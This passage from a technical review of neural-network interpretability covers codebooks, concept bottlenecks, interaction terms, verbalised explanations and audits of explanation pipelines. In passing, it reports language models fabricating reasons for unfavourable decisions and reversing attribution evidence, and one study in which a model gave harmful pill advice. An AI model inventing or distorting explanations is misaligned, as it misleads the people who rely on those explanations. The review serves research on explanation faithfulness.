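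Removal tests can't easily settle which representation is more faithful, because the result depends on how many features researchers remove. For BERT on film reviews, removing the sparse autoencoder's strongest feature left the probe's accuracy at 68.8%, and removing its ten strongest left it at 46.6%. Removing CLVQ-VAE's single code left it at 53.1%, so CLVQ-VAE looks more faithful than the autoencoder when the autoencoder loses one feature, but less faithful when it loses ten. Sparse autoencoders may split one concept among several features, which puts them at a disadvantage when only one is removed.

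Compared with removing ten features, CLVQ-VAE still had the larger effect in 10 of 12 settings, including all six with LLaMA and Qwen. For LLaMA on film reviews, removing the ten features did not change accuracy. But for LLaMA and Qwen, the experiment altered an average over all tokens, while these models make their predictions from the last token, so the comparison shows little about which features they rely on.

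Hard assignment works best when the possible concepts are mutually exclusive. A single occurrence of "thin" usually has one meaning, which one code can represent. But the vector for a whole review may have to represent both a weak plot and strong acting, and a single code can't represent both unless the codebook has an entry for that combination. The last-layer experiments with LACOAT and VQLC mostly assign whole-text vectors like this one to concepts.

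## Building discrete concepts into the model

Most of the methods so far describe an already trained network, so their units may miss something the network uses or include something it doesn't. An alternative is to build the units into the network and make the prediction pass through them.

A concept bottleneck model does this with concepts that people have labelled. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe the design, one function $\phi$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores $c$, and another function $\psi$ predicts the output $y$ from those scores alone:

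$$x \xrightarrow{\;\phi\;} c \xrightarrow{\;\psi\;} y$$

Training requires concept labels as well as correct answers, and it penalises errors in predicting either. For the invented review, $\phi$ might score "strong acting" at 0.9 and "weak plot" at 0.7, and $\psi$ would turn the two numbers into a sentiment score.

An explanation from such a model is correct only if the output depends solely on the listed units and the units mean what their labels say. An engineer can check the first condition by looking at the network's design, but the second needs separate tests, as it does for codes fitted to an already trained network.

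### A codebook in every layer

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, put codebooks inside language models without using any concept labels. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which gather information from other words, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. The researchers placed a codebook, usually with 10,000 codes, after each attention head or each feedforward block. It replaces the component's activation vector $a$ as follows:

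1. Compute the cosine similarity between $a$ and every code.
2. Select the set $S$ of the $k$ most similar codes.
3. Pass on their plain sum, $\sum_{i\in S} c_i$, in place of $a$.

The selected codes have no weights, so each one is either on or off, and the network discards any part of $a$ that they don't reproduce. A choice of 8 codes from 10,000 can carry at most $\log_2\binom{10000}{8}$, or about 91 bits, whereas a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16-bit precision takes up 16,384 bits.

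Tamkin and colleagues started from trained models and fine-tuned the whole network, using the usual language-modelling loss plus a term that keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace. The table shows how often a model with 410 million parameters then predicted the next token of a Wikipedia article correctly:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| No codebooks | 50.5% |
| Attention heads, 8 codes each | 46.7% |
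| Attention heads, 64 codes each | 48.4% |
| Feedforward blocks, 100 codes each | 42.5% |
| Feedforward blocks, 16 smaller codebooks with 64 codes each | 48.5% |
| Smaller model (160 million parameters), no codebooks | 46.8% |

With 8 codes per attention head, the model performed about as well as an ordinary one less than half its size. Codebooks also cut the model's speed roughly in half, even with a fast search for the nearest codes. Performance dropped less on children's stories, where a one-layer model's accuracy fell from 59.3% to 57.9% with attention codebooks and didn't fall with feedforward ones.

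Tamkin and colleagues most closely analysed the model with 8 codes per attention head. This model doesn't fully depend on its codes, because its feedforward blocks still add continuous vectors to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Preventing this would require codebooks on both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks.

To test what the codes meant, the researchers used artificial sequences generated by a machine with 100 known states. Codes identified the current state with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neurons. Swapping the active feedforward codes for those of another state made the network predict as if it were in that other state. This is strong evidence that the labels are correct, but the network's simplicity made it much less accurate. With one code per codebook on both kinds of component, only 63.7% of the transitions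 it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original network.

Natural language has no known set of correct concepts to check the codes against. One code seemed to stand for fighting, but it could be active on the word "the" and inactive on "quarrel" right beside it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information about a word at nearby positions and retrieves it later. If so, "fighting" may be a fair name for the code, but highlighting "the" would mislead readers about which word mattered.

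### Codes for parts of an image

Some image classifiers explain a prediction by comparing parts of the image with learned examples, called prototypes. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) takes its prototypes from a codebook. It freezes the backbone, the part of the network that turns an image into a grid of patch vectors, and fits codes to those vectors with the nearest-code rule. It then replaces the final classifier with one that scores the similarity between each patch and each code, keeps each code's highest score in the image, and adds up these scores with non-negative weights for each class.

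The codebook is discrete, but the classifier receives a continuous score for every code rather than a code's number, so a patch can affect the prediction through codes other than its nearest one.

ProtoQuant needed more training to give short explanations without losing much accuracy. On the CUB bird images, its accuracy was 87.8% with the full codebook but 67.2% when each class could use only ten codes. Pruning and fine-tuning the model raised its accuracy with ten codes per class to 86.1%.

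A ProtoQuant code may not correspond to one part of a bird. A code's purity measures how consistently its best-matching patches contain the same annotated part, such as the beak. ProtoQuant's codes averaged 0.47 out of 1. PIP-Net, an earlier prototype method, scored 0.93 with a fine-tuned backbone and a finer grid, but about 0.35 under conditions closer to ProtoQuant's.

Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DisParQ*, remove the continuous scores from the prediction. Their backbone is DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels. The method describes each image in four steps:

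1. It selects 16 concepts from a learned dictionary of 1,024.
2. It assigns every position on a 32 by 32 grid to exactly one of the 16.
3. It compares the average vector of each concept's region with the concept's prototype. It splits the difference into 16 pieces and replaces each piece with one of 64 stored versions. The result, called an attribute, records how this wheel, for example, differs from a typical wheel.
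4. A small transformer, the decoder, receives only the concept numbers, the map of their positions and the attribute codes. It learns to reproduce the backbone's summary vector for the image, and a linear classifier makes the prediction from that reproduction.

Each attribute takes up 96 bits, because choosing one of 64 versions takes 6 bits and there are 16 pieces. Pardyl and colleagues compared this with other ways of storing attributes, using a dataset of photographs with annotated parts. Every variant started from the same learned concepts and got the same amount of further training:

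| Attribute for each concept | Bits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | No fixed limit | 89.4% |
| 16 pieces, 64 versions of each | 96 | 89.0% |
| One of 4,096 codes, shared by all concepts | 12 | 87.1% |
| One of 64 codes, separate for each concept | 6 | 87.3% |
| None | 0 | 76.7% |

Six bits recover most of the accuracy lost with concepts alone, and another 90 bits add less than two percentage points. The 12-bit version did no better than the 6-bit one, but it also shared its codes among all concepts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra bits. Some of the loss doesn't show up in accuracy. The average cosine distance between the decoder's output and the backbone's vector was 0.042 with continuous attributes and 0.076 with 96 bits.

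A 6-bit attribute can distinguish 64 kinds of wheel, few enough for a person to look through and describe. The 96-bit attribute is also discrete, but it has $2^{96}$ possible values, too many for anyone to inspect.

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its concepts correspond to meaningful parts. When Pardyl and colleagues reduced the number of concepts per image from 16 to 4 in a version with continuous attributes, accuracy rose by half a percentage point, but the average overlap between concept regions and annotated parts fell from 35.9% to 20.6%. A score for how consistently a concept covers the same part across images also fell, from 16.3 to 3.8.

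With the standard 16, people recognised the concepts fairly well. In a study with 120 participants, they picked the region of a new image that matched a given concept 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and 25% for guessing. Pardyl and colleagues still warn that a visually coherent concept may encode a spurious correlation.

### Continuous weights, exact sums

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) keeps concept activations continuous and aims for exact attribution. It builds on B-cos networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input and adds no constants. For any one image, a stack of these layers therefore reduces to a single matrix multiplication. The method inserts a sparse autoencoder at a chosen layer and passes only its reconstruction to the layers above. Each class score is then an exact sum of concept contributions, and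 each concept's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the class score.

Even when the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output, removing a concept can change the output by a different amount than its contribution, because the matrix changes too. For example, a B-cos unit multiplies the usual weighted sum by the cosine between its weights and its input. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and two concepts have activations of 3 and 4, the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, with 1.8 from the first concept and 3.2 from the second. Removing the second concept lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.08, a drop of 3.92 rather than 3.2. In deletion tests, FaCT's contributions still identified influential concepts better than the alternatives the researchers tried.

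The list of contributions can also include concepts that explain little. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few at early layers that were active on every image, and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy. They suspect that these concepts store the average activation. The sum remains exact, but the share of such a concept doesn't help explain what is special about one image.

In the user study, 38 volunteers saw the ten images that activated a concept most strongly and rated how interpretable the concept was, from 1 to 5. They rated FaCT's concepts well above ordinary channels of a B-cos network, at both early and late layers. Different participants saw the same concepts with and without heatmaps of the relevant pixels. For concepts rated 2.5 or less without heatmaps, adding heatmaps raised the ratings, by about half a point on average at early layers. Part of that gain may be chance,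 since items selected for low ratings tend to score higher when other people rate them.

The participants didn't have to name the concepts, and a concept's name can be less certain than its contribution. For one image where the network confused basketball and volleyball, an automatic labelling tool gave the name "rugby" to a concept the researchers had described as a person in a sports shirt, and "flexible" to one they had described as limbs.

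### How information leaks through a bottleneck

A unit can carry information that its label doesn't describe, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the invented sentiment model has learned that long reviews tend to be positive, but its bottleneck has no concept for length. The model could score "strong acting" at 0.84 in long reviews and 0.81 in short ones, and the next layer could learn to use that difference to predict sentiment. A reader would see a high score for "strong acting" in both cases and have no reason to suspect that length affected the prediction.

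With enough continuous scores, the labels may hardly constrain the classifier at all. Let $z$ be an image's vector with $d$ numbers, and let each row of the matrix $T$ be the direction of one named concept. The concept scores are $Tz$, and a linear classifier with weights $W$ computes

$$W(Tz)=(WT)z$$

If $T$ has $d$ linearly independent rows, then $WT$ can equal any matrix with the right dimensions. The concept classifier can therefore copy any linear classifier on the original vector, whatever words label the rows.

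*V2C-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses continuous scores of this kind. Its vision-to-concept tokenizer matches each image to the five nearest entries in a vocabulary of common words and short phrases, and the method builds its bottleneck from the most frequent matches. This quantisation only selects the concepts, and the model then classifies an image using its cosine similarity to each of them. The weights for each class must be non-negative and add up to 1, which prevents the model from copying an arbitrary classifier, but small differences in the scores can still carry information that the concept names don't describe. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses "purple centre" to mean a purple centre.

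Hard codes prevent extra information from passing through decimal values, but it can still pass through combinations of codes. The sentiment model might switch on the code "mentions the photography" whenever a review is long. DisParQ's choice of 16 concepts from 1,024 can carry up to about 116 bits, its attributes up to 1,536 bits, and its map up to 4,096 bits, since each of the map's 1,024 positions has 16 options. Neighbouring positions often share a concept, so real maps carry much less than the maximum, but the decoder could still use information in a region's outline that isn't in the concept's name.

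Leakage can also begin before the bottleneck. By the later layers of a transformer, the vector for each patch or word contains information from the rest of the input, as the code that marked "the" near "quarrel" suggests. A "wheel" code could respond partly to the road around the car, and no restriction after that point would reveal this.

Some designs give unlabelled information its own channel. Madsen and colleagues trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on text that an automatic system had annotated with more than 33,000 concepts. A module before the output layer divides each token's score exactly among known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual, which shows how much of the output the known concepts account for. In the researchers' experiments, models trained with more computing power sent more of their predictions through concepts and less through the residual.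 The scores for known concepts can still carry hidden information, and the layers before the module remain as hard to interpret as usual.

### What it costs and when to pay

Recent image models lose little accuracy on ImageNet:

| Method | Backbone | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 77.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Large | 84.1% | 82.9% |
| ProtoQuant | ViT-B/16 | 80.7% | 80.1% |
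| V2C-CBM | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| DisParQ | DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 83.4% | 83.2% |

FaCT's largest drop in accuracy was just under 3%, compared with B-cos networks without the autoencoder. The drop can be larger on specialised tasks. V2C-CBM averaged 85.6% accuracy over ten datasets, compared with 86.9% for a linear classifier on the same backbone, but in classifying types of aircraft it reached 60.7%, compared with 64.0% for the linear classifier. DisParQ lost 2.2 percentage points in classifying car models.

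For language models, Madsen and colleagues varied the training compute over three orders of magnitude and found that the concept module caused a small loss that stayed constant with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training, so the scaling experiments are better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance.

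Retraining is worth the lost accuracy when the new network will make the decisions and people need to inspect or correct them regularly. A hospital choosing a system for reading scans could accept a slightly less accurate one if doctors could see a misleading concept and switch it off. The case for retraining is stronger when the concepts have passed tests of their meaning, and when the accuracy loss is small on the hospital's own patients, not just on ImageNet.

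Retraining can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made. If a bank's network rejected a loan application last year, its replacement may have lost the shortcut that caused the rejection, or learned a new one. Models with similar accuracy can still make different decisions, as Schwenke and Atzmueller's networks often did. Two models with accuracies of 83.4% and 83.2% could in principle disagree on a third of all images, if they made their mistakes on different ones.

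Freezing the backbone helps only partly. When Tamkin and colleagues trained just the codebooks and left the 410-million-parameter model unchanged, its accuracy fell to 31.2%, so a usable version required changing the model. ProtoQuant keeps its backbone fixed while training the codebook, but Pardyl and colleagues note that the original recipe first fine-tunes the backbone on the target dataset. DisParQ leaves its backbone unchanged and imitates the summary vector, but its decoder may compute that vector differently. Its concepts explain the decoder's prediction, so an auditor explaining the original classifier would still need to test that classifier directly.

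## Turning units into logical and verbal statements

A list of units, such as highlighted words, doesn't show how the units combine. For example, "acting" and "shines" each have a Shapley value of 0.5 whether the model needs both words or either one alone is enough, so rewording the scores can't recover the difference. Running the model again to compute interaction terms can distinguish the two cases.

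An interaction term is the part of the output that a group of features adds beyond what its smaller groups already provide. Write $f(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present, and suppose it is 0 when there are none. For a single feature, the term is the output with that feature alone. For a pair,

$$\mu_{ij}=f(\{i,j\})-f(\{i\})-f(\{j\})$$

If the model needs both words (AND), neither does anything alone, and the pair's term is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If either word is enough (OR), each has a term of 1, and the pair's term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The negative term cancels a double count, since the second word adds nothing once the first is there. For a group $L$ of any size,

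$$\mu_L=\sum_{S\subseteq L}(-1)^{|L|-|S|}f(S)$$

*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) shows that a Shapley value shares each term equally among the features in its group. Each word therefore gets half of 1 under AND, and 1 minus half of 1 under OR:

| Model | Term for "acting" | Term for "shines" | Term for the pair | Shapley value of each word |
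|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The XOR model outputs 1 if exactly one of the two words is present. In a review that contains both, each word has a Shapley value of 0, the same as a word the model never uses.

Interaction terms can also show what "but" does in the invented review. Its score of +0.10 fits at least two models:

| Role of "but" | Term for "thin" | Term for "but" | Term for the pair | Scores of "thin" and "but" |
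|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint praise | −0.60 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.60, +0.10 |
| Softens the complaint | −0.70 | 0 | +0.20 | −0.60, +0.10 |

In the second model, "thin" costs 0.70 without "but", and the two words together cost 0.50.

The number of terms grows quickly, from 255 for eight words to 1,048,575 for twenty. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes a compromise called n-Shapley values, which include interactions only up to a chosen size. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) cites evidence that most interactions in most deep networks are close to zero, so a few strong ones may be enough to approximate the output.

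The same paper also allows OR terms, which count when any feature in the group is present. The OR model can then be described with one term instead of three. The three terms, with values 1, 1 and −1, describe it equally exactly, so the logical form of an explanation depends partly on which kinds of term its author allows.

### Queries about combinations and absences

Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, use interaction terms to score logical formulas, which they call queries. A query combines features with "and" and "not", which are enough to express any logical relationship. The score of a query is the sum of the terms that satisfy it:

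| Query | Terms included | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "acting" | "acting" and the pair | 1 | 0 |
| "acting" and "shines" | The pair | 1 | −1 |
| "acting" and not "shines" | "acting" | 0 | 1 |

The two models now get different explanations. Under OR, "acting" scores 0 because removing it changes nothing while "shines" is still there. The −1 for the combination means the words are redundant, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence against the film.

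A query about a word's absence is also easy to misread. When the terms come from running the model on reduced inputs, the score of "not thin" is the model's output without "thin", which is 1.20 in the additive version of the review. This score is not credit for lacking a thin plot, since the original review contains the word.

Queries can overlap, so their scores need not add up to the output. Dividing each term by the number of queries that include it restores conservation. With one query per word, this division gives the ordinary Shapley values.

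Schnake and colleagues can also compute the terms with a version of LRP that follows relevance along paths through the network. The term for a group is the total relevance of the paths that visit all of its features and no others. For the sentence "That was not bad", ordinary LRP gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". The query for both words together also scored high, but the queries for either word without the other scored low. These query scores support a statement about negation that separate word scores can't.

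The researchers used the scores to predict how a facial-expression classifier would respond to photographs of faces with the mouth or eyes covered. The scores for "not mouth" and "not eyes", computed from the original photographs, correlated with the classifier's outputs on copies in which a program had painted over those areas.

A user may not know which query to ask, so Schnake and colleagues search for the query whose pattern of included and excluded terms correlates best with the terms' values. To keep the search manageable, they compute terms only for groups of up to four features. For text, they also restrict each part of a query to consecutive words and allow "and" at most twice.

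They tried the search on 36 film-review sentences of the form "A but B", where the two halves have opposite sentiments. For "Strange it is, but delightfully so", the best query was "delightfully" and not "Strange it is". The best query included words from B in 83.9% of the sentences and excluded words from A in 93.5%. The researchers concluded that the model ignores the first half. As a check, they gave the model only the second half of 410 such sentences, and its accuracy fell from 84.63% to 84.39%, a difference of one sentence.

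Neither result shows that the model ignores A. The researchers chose sentences whose overall sentiment matches B, so B alone should lead to the right label even if the model normally takes A into account. The search can also exclude words that count against the prediction. Suppose a model adds −0.60 for "thin" and +0.90 for "shines". With equal weights, the query "shines" and not "thin" has a correlation of 0.89 with the terms, compared with 0.70 for "shines" alone, so the search would choose it even though "thin" lowers the output by 0.60. A better check would keep B, replace A with praise and measure how much the output changes.

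### Logical relations in ordinary attribution scores

The XOR example suggests that some attributions will miss logical relations even when they are computed accurately. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested this in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, using artificial datasets whose correct labels follow from AND, OR and XOR rules. Each dataset with several kinds of rule also contained inputs irrelevant to the label. If an attribution method works as users expect, every input needed for the label should score higher than all the irrelevant ones.

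They compared 14 methods on 21 datasets, focusing on networks that had reached 100% accuracy. No method consistently passed. Integrated Gradients did best on average, but it scored at least one needed input no higher than an irrelevant one in about 26% of cases, with the two classes weighted equally. The figure was 45% for KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and 53% for the worst method, a version of LRP. XOR rules were generally the hardest.

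These failures may not all be errors in the attributions. A network can give the right label every time while its numerical output still varies slightly with an irrelevant input, and an accurate attribution would show that. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this limitation, but a reader would still wrongly take the high score to mean that the input matters to the label.

Scores for pairs of inputs preserved more of the logic than scores for single inputs. The researchers built class tables from the attributions, as they had done for time series, and used the tables to predict the network's output. Tables of pairs were more accurate than tables of single inputs for all 14 methods. Accuracy rose from 50% to 63% with Integrated Gradients and from 60% to 76% with attention. Most methods score only single inputs, so the researchers copied those scores into a grid of pairs. For those methods,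 the gain came from recording which input values occurred together across the dataset, since the copied scores contained no new information.

### From scores to sentences

Most readers prefer a sentence to a table of terms. A template is the simplest way to produce one. MorphoSHAP, for example, inserts the size, shape and score of an image region into a fixed sentence. The alternative is to give the scores to a language model, which writes the sentence, as LACOAT does in its last module.

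Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) compare the two approaches in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. They define a verbaliser as any function that discretises attribution scores and expresses the result in natural language. They measure how much of the attribution a sentence retains by its coverage, the share of the total attribution magnitude that belongs to the words it mentions.

Their template method looks for groups of nearby words with high scores, joins neighbouring words into phrases and inserts the best ones into prewritten sentences. For the other method, they gave GPT-3.5 the text with a score in brackets after each word and asked for an explanation. Ten people then saw the explanations and tried to guess how a BERT model had classified film reviews and news articles. They also rated how easy each explanation was to understand, on a scale from 1 to 7:

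| Explanation | Correct guesses, reviews | Ease, reviews | Correct guesses, news | Ease, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.02 |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.77 |

People found GPT-3.5's explanations the easiest to understand on both tasks, but their guesses on news articles were slightly less accurate with these explanations than with the others. The high accuracy on film reviews is hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's drafts often named the predicted label, and the researchers deleted it and its close synonyms, but the remaining text could still have hinted at the answer.

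GPT-3.5 also changed some of the evidence. It interpreted negative scores correctly in all the news explanations but in only 72.5% of the film review explanations, where it often confused a negative score with negative sentiment. In one case it turned "good premise" into "bad premise". It also added associations, such as a remark that certain words express positive emotions, to 47.5% of the review explanations and 90% of the news explanations. Participants liked these associations, but they came from GPT-3.5, not the BERT model. A template can't make such changes, but it can still repeat an attribution that misrepresents the model.

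### Do the sentences help predict the model?

An explanation of one answer should help someone predict the model's other answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used this idea to compare verbalised attributions with explanations that models write about themselves. They gave three language models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without and once with an explanation of the first answer.

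The attributions came from MExGen, which ranked the sentences and words of the passage. Templates then quoted the highest-ranked sentence, the highest-ranked word or both, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same evidence as a fluent sentence. The models' own explanations were either step-by-step reasoning before the answer or a justification requested with it. For Llama-3-8B, the explanations changed the share of exactly correct predictions by the following numbers of percentage points. The last column repeats the test with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge:

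| Explanation | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +17.9 |
| Top sentence | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Justification of the answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Rewritten evidence | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The highest-scoring word is nearly useless on its own. For a question about who patented a steam engine in 1805, that word was "Arthur", while the highest-scoring sentence named Arthur Woolf, the engine and the date. Rewriting the evidence to make it more fluent removed most of the benefit of quoting it.

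But the judge may have used the quoted sentences to answer the second question. In Hong and Roth's formal description, the judge receives the passage, but the prompts in their appendix don't contain it. If the judge saw only those prompts, a quoted sentence would supply part of the missing text. Randomly chosen sentences raised accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the attribution selected more useful ones. Still, many unanswerable questions in this dataset closely resemble answerable ones about the same passage, and a sentence that matters for one question may contain the answer to another.

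The results also depend on more than the evidence. With GPT-5-mini, adding the top word to the top sentence halved the gain, even though the judge still had the whole sentence. The gain from the top sentence was less than a quarter as large with DeepSeek-R1 as with GPT-5-mini.

Step-by-step reasoning has a similar problem. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage or the task rather than about Llama. As Hong and Roth note, nobody knows how closely a judge's gains match those of human readers.

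### Describing groups of neurons

Language models can also describe units inside a network. An attribution graph traces one output of a model back through its neurons to the input tokens, with each link weighted by its contribution. People usually have to inspect such a graph by hand to work out what each part does. ADAG, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) present in *ADAG*, automates this in four steps:

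1. It traces the graph and keeps neurons whose attribution passes a threshold, by default 0.5% of the output score that it traces.
2. It gives each neuron two profiles. One lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other lists how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token.
3. It groups neurons with similar profiles into supernodes.
4. One language model, the explainer, proposes descriptions of each supernode, and another, the simulator, tests them.

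In step 3, two neurons count as similar only if both their input profiles and their output profiles are similar. ADAG computes the cosine similarity of the input profiles, $a$, and of the output profiles, $c$, sets negative values to zero, and takes the harmonic mean, $2ac/(a+c)$. If $a$ is 0.9 and $c$ is 0.1, the similarity is 0.18. If the neurons push the output in opposite directions, it is 0. ADAG averages this similarity over all the texts in which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering with a hand-chosen number of clusters.

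In step 4, ADAG tests a description by giving the simulator only that description and the texts, and having it predict the supernode's scores. The description is rated by the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true scores, where 1 is perfect. ADAG generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the best one for the inputs and the best one for the outputs.

Arora and colleagues tried this on the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For eight supernodes that people had already identified in Llama 3.1 8B, the automatic descriptions of the inputs scored 0.774 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.779. For the outputs, the automatic descriptions scored higher, at 0.812 against 0.648. However, ADAG chose the best of 20 candidates by the same score used in the comparison, an advantage the expert did not have.

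A description can predict a supernode's scores without correctly describing its effect on the model, so the researchers also changed the neurons to test that effect. The name "Dallas Texas" fits well with the result of switching off that supernode, which lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

Other names matched their groups' effects less well. The researchers also studied a prompt that led the same model to give harmful advice about taking pills in 28% of its answers. Switching off "pills safety redirect" raised this share to 88%, as its name would suggest. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and doubling its activity raised it to 38%. One would expect the opposite effects from a group of neurons that deflects unsafe requests. Switching off "urgent medication reminders" also stopped the harmful answers,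 but Arora and colleagues think that this group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general.

### Causes, intentions and confidence

A sentence can easily make a stronger claim than the scores support. Each of these statements about the invented review needs different evidence:

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| "Shines" has a score of +0.90, relative to a blank sentence | The attribution |
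| Without "shines", the output would fall to −0.30 | A run of the model without the word |
| "But" softens the effect of "thin" | An interaction term |
| The model forgives a weak plot if the acting is good | Tests on reviews with many combinations of plot and acting |

The second statement is causal, and an attribution score alone can't establish it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. The sizes of the scores and effects correlated modestly, at 0.26 and 0.28 in two settings. Their directions, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, showed no significant agreement, so even the phrase "counted in favour" could be wrong.

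The word "forgives" in the last statement attributes an intention to the model. A combination of tests could show that good acting reduces the effect of a weak plot, but the model might produce this effect by giving less weight to anything before "but". A reader who believes that the model forgives weak plots would expect the same result when the review mentions the acting first.

Language models may also invent reasons because a decision seems to need one. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined language models' explanations of unfavourable decisions, written from SHAP scores. Two small models stated the direction of a feature's effect correctly only 71% to 76% of the time. Across all the models tested, 86% of direction errors presented a feature that favoured the person as a reason for the decision against them. On a set of German credit records, many of the errors involved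 facts that sound bad but had favourable scores, such as having no checking account. When nothing in the prompt supported the decision, the language model made up a reason.

Software can catch some of these mistakes. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a draft, then compares them with the SHAP table and returns any errors for correction. This check would flag a favourable feature described as unfavourable, but it doesn't cover claims such as "the model forgives a weak plot", because the table contains nothing to compare them with.

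Confident wording is another problem. A large score measures the size of a contribution, not how certain it is, but "The model clearly relied on 'shines'" suggests strong evidence. Another attribution method might rank the words differently. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) cites work showing that fluent explanations from language models can sustain people's trust in wrong outputs. A template could at least state the method and baseline, and mention any disagreement between methods.

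Predictions about specific changes are easier to verify than general accounts of a model's reasons. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to predict how the original's answers to multiple-choice questions would change without a hint such as "Hint: B". The trained copy was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for an untrained copy and 58.1% for a different model with the same kind of training. Li and colleagues advise checking such statements with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high, which in this case means removing the hint and running the original model again.

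## Testing what was lost

Removing the hint and rerunning the model tests a single statement. But most discrete explanations go through several conversions, and each one can lose something. A test of the finished explanation doesn't show where a loss occurred and may miss it altogether, so an audit should test each step separately against a control:

| Question | Test | Control | Sign of failure |
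|---|---|---|---|
| Is the attribution right about the model? | Change the scored parts one at a time and compare the effects with the scores | The same scores in shuffled order | The real scores match the effects no better than the shuffled ones, or have the wrong signs |
| Does the selection preserve the prediction? | Run the model on the selected parts alone, then on everything else | Random parts, equal in number and size | Random parts do about as well |
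| Does replacing the evidence with its unit preserve the prediction? | Put the unit's vector or pattern in place of the original and run the rest of the model | Random units that occur equally often | The prediction often changes, or random units do about as well |
| Does the label fit the unit? | Use the label to predict where the unit is active in new inputs | Labels of equally common units, plus a broader and a narrower label | Another label predicts as well or better |
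| Does the final statement follow? | Use the statement to predict the model's output on altered inputs, then run the model | Predictions from a statement about a different input | Both sets of predictions are equally accurate |

A random control has to mask as many units as the method it is compared with. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (2025) studies image generators that build pictures from codebook entries, and finds the entries that matter for a class of object. Masking the entries chosen by one version of the method lowered a classifier's accuracy by 42.4%, while masking random entries lowered it by 42.2%. But the method masked about 46 entries on average and the control masked about 64, so the method's entries probably mattered more individually. A control with 46 random entries would show by how much.

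### An invented audit

Suppose a team explains a sentiment model's predictions for 1,000 film reviews. For each review, it selects three words, replaces their vectors with codes, labels the codes and writes a sentence such as "The model relied on a complaint about the plot". All the figures are invented:

| Step | Measure | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Correlation between the scores and the effects of removing each word | 0.81 | 0.02 |
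| Selection | Same prediction from the three words alone | 93% | 54% |
| Unit | Same prediction after codes replace the three words' vectors | 61% | 58% |
| Label | Overlap between where the code is active and where the label applies | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Statement | Readers correctly guess the model's prediction from the sentence | 90% | 52% |

The codes have lost most of what the later layers use. When they replace the words, the share of preserved predictions falls from 93% to 61%. Random codes score only three percentage points lower, a gap that could easily be chance with 1,000 reviews. Judged by the last row alone, the explanation would still look excellent.

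The readers succeeded anyway because they didn't need to know how the model works. Anyone who reads "a complaint about the plot" will guess "negative", and a good sentiment model usually gives that answer. The team's final test was easier than the one in the procedure. If the team had asked readers how the output would change without the complaint, the loss would probably have shown up.

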